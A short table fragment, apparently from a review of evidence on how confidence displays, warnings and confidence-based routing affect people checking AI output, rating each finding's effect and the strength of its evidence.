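| Help with locating and checking doubt | Faster review and fewer wasted checks; no significant gain in correct judgements | Weak to moderate: 18 people, several features tested together |
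| Frequency of warnings | People pay less attention to repeated security warnings; no known limit for hedges | Weak: inference from other kinds of warning |
| Routing by confidence | Can find more errors per review if the score separates right from wrong | Sound in theory, but untested against displayed confidence in the studies above |
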